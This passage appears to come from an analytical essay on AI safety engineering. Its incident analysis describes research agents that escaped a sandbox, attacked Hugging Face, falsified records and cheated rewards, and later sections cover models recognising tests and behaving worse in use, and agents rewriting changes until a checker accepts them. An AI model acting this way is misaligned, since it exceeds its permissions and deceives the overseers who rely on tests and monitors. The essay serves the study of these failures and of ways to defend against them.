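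The comparison is useful, but the essay takes little from Perrow's theory beyond the inevitability of accidents. It does not analyze complexity or coupling, and it treats accidents as an acceptable tradeoff much more readily than Perrow does.

OpenAI provides better evidence for this reading. It describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals, which does sound like small problems combining. But a combination that is rare for one agent can be likely across a whole run. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model. Suppose 10,000 agents ran and 2,200 had such tasks. If each of those 2,200 had a one-in-1,000 chance (an invented figure) of starting a message board, the chance that at least one would start one is 1 − 0.999²²⁰⁰, or about 89%.

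Agents had started message boards before, and some people at OpenAI had seen them. Perrow might therefore have attributed this incident to avoidable mistakes, as he did with Chernobyl.

### A failure to take known precautions?

Many security specialists see little new in the incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says that the attacker used familiar techniques, though with new speed and autonomy, and repeats old advice to isolate anything that runs code and limit what each credential can do. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and did not act on others.

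The dates are the best evidence for this reading. OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the breach and proof of a takeover six days before it. It had also left its reasoning monitors off. None of the remedies required a scientific discovery.

In OpenAI's defence, it had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. This explains why the first barrier failed, but it is a weaker excuse for the others, because defence in depth is meant to protect against unexpected failures.

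### A failure of alignment?

OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports, and the agents' written reasoning supports this. They were told to use only the intended flaw. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did so. A few agents refused to take part.

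Training had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI found cases in which agents earned rewards for cheating or tampering with their environment. In one training run that contributed to the research model, out-of-bounds probing and serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common over time. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

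When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A security specialist can take this as proof that an available precaution would have worked, but an alignment researcher can reply that a model is not safe if its good behaviour depends on someone remembering to add the right instructions.

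### Narayanan and Kapoor's middle position

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who reject p(doom) estimates, tried to combine the security and alignment readings in a September 2026 essay on their website, AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish alignment, which changes the AI system itself, from control, which restrains it from outside. They think known control methods would have prevented the incident, so they see it as primarily a security problem. But they disagree with security specialists who consider control solved, because they think more capable agents will need better controls.

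They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and favour standards for how companies organise safety work. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a product's release.

Poor security explains how the agents got out, and poor alignment explains why they tried. Together, these explanations fit the evidence better than any of the three readings alone. Narayanan and Kapoor's further claim, that extra money would do more good spent on control than on alignment, is harder to establish from one incident. Controls work only when they are switched on, and OpenAI had left several off. A well-aligned model would have held back even without them, but nobody yet knows how to train that restraint reliably.

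Experiments could help distinguish the readings. OpenAI could rerun the evaluation in a sealed copy of its network, with the same model and every standard precaution in place. If the agents stayed inside, that would support the security reading. If they escaped through interactions that no competent reviewer had foreseen, the incident would look more like a normal accident. Researchers could also give agents a harmless way to cheat on many ordinary tasks, some of them solvable. If the agents regularly cheated after acknowledging that it was forbidden, the problem would lie more in the model than in ExploitGym. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that many other cases of OpenAI agents misbehaving during evaluations have since come to light, which already counts against the incident being a freak coincidence.

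### How accident investigators work

Air crash investigators try to prevent the next accident, and leave blame and compensation to the courts. They first preserve the evidence, including the flight recorders, then establish the sequence of events, and only then debate the causes. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the agency that regulates airlines, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It publishes its findings and recommends changes, but cannot force anyone to adopt them.

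Leveson's method for this work is Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST). It uses the same control loops as STPA, but starts from an accident that has already happened. Her 2019 handbook divides it into five parts:

1. Collect the basic facts about the system, the hazard and the events, and turn anything puzzling into a question.
2. Draw the control structure that was supposed to prevent the accident.
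3. For each person, program or organisation in it, find out what they did and why it seemed right to them at the time.
4. Look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication, commercial pressure or gradual change.
5. Recommend improvements, assign someone to each, and check later whether they worked.

The third part is the most valuable here. OpenAI's report gives the on-call staff's advice of 27 June but not their reasons. Perhaps signs of hacking looked normal during a test of hacking, or stopping a run was costly and nobody was sure who could order it. Each explanation would call for a different remedy. Leveson warns investigators against writing that someone "failed to" act, because this judges the person when the investigator should be asking why they didn't act.

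Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan adapted this kind of thinking to AI agents in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). They sort the causes of incidents into the system (for example, its training data), its context (such as a malicious instruction on a web page) and errors in the agent's own processing, such as misunderstanding a request. They say investigators need three kinds of information to tell these causes apart: logs of the agent's activity, including its reasoning; documentation of the system and access to it; and details of the tools it used. Public reports seldom include this information, so developers would have to keep it and give it to investigators on request.

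Wijk and colleagues had excellent logs by this standard. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, though many had gaps and about 7% contained records that agents had falsified, apparently as experiments. But they could not run the research model, which OpenAI had already shut down, or inspect OpenAI's infrastructure directly. They spent six days on the premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report notes any removal important to their conclusions. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, and they admit they could not rule out that it deceived them.

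The agreed scope was a more serious limit. It excluded how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's remedies would be effective. The security and alignment readings depend on these questions, and most of the public evidence about them comes from OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine training and planned remedies in future. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take months.

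## Where AI systems differ from the systems these methods were built for

Safety engineers developed their methods for valves, relays, aircraft and conventional software. They could usually assume that each part had a stated function, they knew the conditions of use, the system would not change after they analysed it, no part would work against the safeguards, and small accidents would come before large ones. None of these assumptions fully holds for AI, although some are easier to repair than others.

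### Parts with a stated function

A pressure valve comes with a document stating the pressure at which it should open, and an engineer can test the valve against it. The National Academies point out that a machine-learning component has no such document. Its specification is its set of training examples. Nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so engineers have to assume that the component will behave sensibly between the examples.

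Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a model's design determines how it learns, but not what it will learn. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

AI error rates are also far too high for safety-critical uses. The National Academies compare a leading image classifier, which is 97% accurate, with the one-in-a-billion error rate that engineers commonly require of safety-critical systems. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times higher. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a car's camera sees the same object many times, but repeated views would not close so wide a gap. Backup components would provide only limited help, because AI models often make the same mistakes.

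Engineers can still write a specification for the system around the component, but for the component itself, the National Academies suggest specifying the data. Engineers list the situations a car will meet, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, set a target accuracy for each, and collect enough examples to reach it. Ordinary training reduces the average error and tends to do poorly on rare cases, whereas this approach can set the strictest targets for the most dangerous situations. The approach suits a car's camera better than the grid-maintenance agent, because engineers can list types of junction much more easily than types of program.

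### Known conditions of use

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which designers intend a system to work. For a self-driving car, it might be motorways in daylight and clear weather. Engineers analyse the hazards within those conditions, so their results do not show that the car is safe on city streets or in snow.

Khlaaf argued in 2023 that general-purpose models have no such domain and that their risk is therefore "intractable" to evaluate, because people can use them in countless ways, each with different risks. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model, describing the application, the people involved, how harm could reach them, any legally protected characteristics such as age or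 disability, and the assets at stake.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe a humanoid robot that needs different safeguards in different settings. In a care home, it has to limit its force when it touches frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important safeguard may be a way to disable it before maintenance starts. One of the three advised on an electric motor that could drive a car's wheels in several arrangements. In their experience, analysing every possible arrangement is harder than analysing one actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

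Assessing each use separately is less effective against dangers that come from the model itself. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test with a narrow purpose, and a written description of that purpose would not have kept them to it.

Keeping a system inside its domain can require AI. A car may need machine learning to recognise fog, and the National Academies warn that such a detector will make mistakes too. By contrast, if the grid operator's domain excludes installing changes when demand is above 90% of capacity, the operator needs only an ordinary meter to enforce that limit. But this rule would not have prevented the winter blackout, because the agent had installed both changes months earlier.

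### A system that stays the same

Safety engineers have traditionally focused on the decision to put a system into use and examined later updates less closely. This worked reasonably well for aircraft, which change slowly. AI developers release new versions much faster, and McDermid and colleagues note that users can also adapt a model after its release.

A model can become less reliable when its surroundings change, even if nobody has altered it. Suppose a medical system misreads 1% of common cases and 20% of rare ones. At the hospital where its developers tested it, 2% of cases are rare, so it misreads about 1.4% overall. At another hospital, where those same rare conditions make up 30% of cases, it misreads 6.7%.

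A system on public roads or in a hospital will also encounter things that did not exist when its developers trained it, such as new types of vehicle or new diseases. The National Academies say designers of such systems need an "outer loop", in which they detect these novelties, collect data on them and retrain the system. This is good advice, but each round of retraining produces a component that the original analysis did not cover.

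Much of the analysis can still apply when the grid agent is updated. A new version does not change what counts as a blackout or who can order a rollback. The operator can refuse automatic updates and run the same tests on every version. But a single approval is no longer enough, and McDermid and colleagues expect safety cases for general-purpose AI to change along with the models.

Repeated tests reveal a change in how a model tends to behave only if it behaves the same way in tests as in use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls test recognition, where a model can tell that it is being tested, "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

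### Parts that do not work against the safeguards

A relay's chance of sticking doesn't depend on whether anyone is testing it or how weak the safeguards around it are, so engineers can describe its failures with a probability. If an AI system is searching for a gap in its safeguards, whether a gap exists matters much more than how large it is.

The grid's checker stops nine out of ten harmful changes if they are honest mistakes. But an agent that pursues a harmful change and can rewrite it after each rejection has an 88% chance of getting at least one of 20 versions through, assuming each has an independent 10% chance of passing. If the agent can work out what the checker tests for, it may need only one version to get through.

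The agent need not be hostile, since retraining it on approved changes can have a similar effect.

Search also changes which repairs are worth making. Suppose faulty changes reach the grid by two routes, each responsible for half the accidents. Closing one route halves the number of accidents if the faults are random, but may achieve almost nothing against an agent that can switch to the other.

Repeated attempts do give the operator one advantage, a record of rejections. Stopping the agent after its first deliberate attempt would reduce its chance of getting past the checker from 88% to 10%. But the checker already stops about nine honest mistakes a year, and the operator would have to distinguish those from deliberate attempts.

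### Evidence that models recognise tests

Older machines have also behaved differently in tests. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers designed that software to do this, whereas AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

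The real records came from public sources and may not resemble a company's traffic. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, so the results measure what models can recognise rather than how often they consider the question unprompted.

Models seldom mention that they might be in a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internal activity they could inspect. In all six, a simple statistical measure of that activity distinguished tests from ordinary conversations fairly well. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the internal measure barely predicted which responses contained such a sign.

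*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites similar findings from Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers found internal signs that a model thought it was being tested in about 26% of problems from a well-known programming test and 16% of those in a destructive-coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations. An operator who searched an agent's written reasoning for phrases such as "this may be a test" could therefore miss many cases.

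### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The best evidence comes from experiments that change whether a model recognises it is being tested, without changing the task. A model took more covert actions when OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they inserted such reasoning. Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to mention being tested. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), this made harmful actions more likely in some scenarios designed to tempt the model.

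Other studies have found smaller or less consistent effects. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 experiment in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another in which the effect varied in size and direction between models.

The model's belief about what is being tested may explain some of this. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that one model, Qwen3-32B, had a 24 to 46 percentage point higher rate of complying with requests in a safety test when its reasoning described a test of ability than when it described a test of safety.

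In *SayDo* (2026), language models controlled simulated robots in hazardous tasks. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the most obviously dangerous tasks could have made the model both more suspicious and more careful. Suspicion did not always prevent unsafe actions. In one run, the model reasoned that the right answer might be to refuse, decided that the test probably required it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

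A model's behaviour in tests can differ substantially from its behaviour in use, and nobody can yet predict the size or direction of the difference for a new model. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one of Anthropic's models because the model's outputs referred to being tested so often that the results would not be reliable.

### Which safety claims survive

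Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical example of what this means for a safety claim. A model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that it will scheme in no more than 10% of cases in use. If testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the true rate is 25% and the claim is false, even though the test result was well below the limit. More runs of the same test would make the 5% estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

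Some claims are more robust than others. For the grid agent, assuming that it behaves better in tests than in use:

| Claim based on a test | What remains of it |
|---|---|
| The agent can write a harmful change that passes the checker | Still true |
| The agent hides faults in 5% of its changes | The true figure is higher |
| The agent hides faults in fewer than 10% of its changes | May be false |

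Because the checker is ordinary software, the operator can still measure how well it works by planting faulty changes, but can no longer assume that the agent will fail at the same rate on the real grid as in a test copy.

*A Calibrated Instrument* describes one attempt to make a model's behaviour in tests more realistic. Researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved as it did with real users. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a grid operator who rents a model would not normally have.

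### Security engineering as an alternative

Security engineers have always assumed an adversary. Khlaaf distinguishes safety engineers, who try to stop a system from harming its surroundings, from security engineers, who try to stop hostile people or conditions in the surroundings from harming the system. An AI agent that evades its safeguards fits neither description well. The harm is to its surroundings, as in a safety problem, but the agent searches for gaps as an attacker would, using permissions that the operator gave it.

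Many security practices remain useful, including red teaming and giving each program as few permissions as possible. Khlaaf complains, however, that AI researchers have changed the meaning of red teaming. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, the term often means trying to make a model produce harmful output, which Khlaaf considers closer to stress testing.

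The grid operator could run an exercise of the original kind by instructing a copy of the agent to get a harmless, secretly marked change past the checker and the engineer. This would test the staff as well as the software, and it would be informative whether or not the agent would ever try this without being told to.

If the exercise got nothing through, the operator would know only that this attacker had not found a gap. A more capable model might find one next year. McDermid and colleagues raise a similar problem with safety cases that claim a model cannot cause a disaster, since the claim is only as strong as the red team that tried to disprove it.

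Setting priorities is also difficult with security methods. Khlaaf notes that common systems for scoring threats produce subjective numbers and rate individual weaknesses instead of the whole design. An analyst who looks only for attacks may also miss accidents that need no attacker, such as the winter blackout. Khlaaf suggests making security analysis part of a broader safety assessment that treats threats as one kind of hazard. For the grid, this seems better than choosing between security and safety methods.

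### Small accidents before large ones

Engineers have learned much of what they know from accidents, after which they could usually repair the damage or at least build a better machine. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) accept some learning by doing for new technologies, but not as the main strategy where a failure could be irreversible or threaten humanity's existence, because there might be no chance to apply the lesson.

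Small accidents could still warn of larger ones. If small accidents are 100 times as common as large ones and both occur at random, the chance that a large one comes first is 1 in 101. If an agent avoids minor misbehaviour that would get it shut down, small accidents might become only as common as large ones, and the chance would rise to 1 in 2. These figures are invented, but they show why a record without accidents is less reassuring for a system that can adapt to its overseers.

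So far, AI has produced many small incidents, including some with no lasting damage. This is encouraging if large accidents would have similar causes. An incident where a model misunderstands an instruction may reveal little about a more capable model that understands the instruction and evades it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest applying resilience methods to early warnings and near misses, so that people can impose controls before a system becomes dangerous.

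### What AI makes easier

Safety engineers also have some advantages with AI that they lacked with reactors and aircraft. Software can record every command an agent gives and every message it receives. Plane crash investigators often have to reconstruct what the pilots knew, but an AI developer can keep the exact text a model was given. However, the model's written reasoning may leave out part of what influenced it.

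Developers can also rerun an event with one detail changed. In the experiments on test recognition, researchers inserted a thought into a model's reasoning and watched what the model did next. Nobody could rerun the Three Mile Island accident with an operator who suspected the instruments. Researchers usually need many repetitions because a model's output can vary between runs, but each repetition takes few resources.

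Running copies in parallel makes large tests much faster. The grid agent would need 300 years to make the 3 million changes required to support a claim that its failure rate is below one in a million. A thousand copies working at the same pace on simulated grids would make them in under four months. The copies would all share the same flaws, which is useful here because the operator wants to find this model's flaws. The results would still depend on how closely the simulation resembled the real grid and whether the agent behaved differently in simulation.

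Operators can undo many software changes and return to an earlier model within minutes, while replacing a badly designed reactor takes years. This is a good reason to let agents begin with work that people can reverse. But restoring a power grid's software does not bring back anyone who died in a blackout, and deleting a model does not recover data it has already sent elsewhere.

### Guarding a component that nobody can trust

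Bloomfield and Rushby write that engineers can make a system dependable by avoiding faults, tolerating them when they occur, or managing the failures that result, for example by bringing a faulty train to a safe stop. For critical systems, engineers rely mainly on avoiding faults, which requires a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for AI at present, and regard proposals for guaranteed safe AI as speculative.

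They therefore prefer to guard the AI with simpler components that engineers can fully analyse, an approach they call the dependability perspective. Under the alternative, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to justify confidence in the AI itself through careful training, testing and internal restrictions. They see a range of options between the two and think both have merit.

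On the grid, a guard could be a short program that limits the total demand that all the other programs may disconnect. In the winter blackout, the grid was 500 megawatts short and could tolerate a surplus of up to 300 megawatts, so the guard would have allowed no more than 800 megawatts of disconnections. The first program would have disconnected its 500 megawatts, and the guard would have blocked the second. The guard works regardless of how the agent reasons or whether it is honest, provided that the guard's measurements are accurate and the agent cannot change the guard.

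Many guards cannot be simple. A guard that stops a car from hitting a pedestrian must first recognise the pedestrian, which usually requires AI. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest guarding that AI in turn with simpler or different systems, until engineers can analyse the last guard conventionally. McDermid and colleagues are sceptical of safety cases that rely on one AI as evidence that another is safe, because of the risk of common-cause failure.

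### The case for treating AI as ordinary software risk

For decades, engineers have used components they could not fully trust. Bloomfield and Rushby compare their approach with earlier methods for using off-the-shelf software, or software "of uncertain pedigree", inside critical systems. On this view, an AI model is another such component. A grid operator, for example, should limit what the model can do, check its output and plan for its failure, and can do so without a theory of how AI might deceive people.

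There are good reasons to see AI as an ordinary technology. The National Academies likewise treat machine learning as one component of a larger system, and ask engineers to make the whole system meet the required level of safety even though that component can't. Their recommendations cover redundancy, monitoring and better data, most of which would be familiar to an engineer who had never worked with AI. But they go further than calling AI ordinary, because they also conclude that current components fall short of safety-critical standards and call for a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning and safety engineering.

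The National Academies' report also has a narrow scope. It deals with physical harm from systems such as cars, medical robots and power grids, does not focus on chatbots, and describes knowledge as of the end of 2024. The Academies say that wider concerns about AI safety may still deserve urgent attention. The report therefore supports the ordinary-software view much better for a grid controller than for an agent that can write any program and use the internet.

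The view is most convincing when a component has a narrow job, limited permissions and an output that something simpler can check. Off-the-shelf software may contain serious faults, but it does not normally rewrite its output until a guard accepts it or persuade an engineer to grant an exception. Security engineers do deal with hostile programs, but they usually remove them, whereas the grid operator wants to keep the agent and let it change the software that controls the grid.
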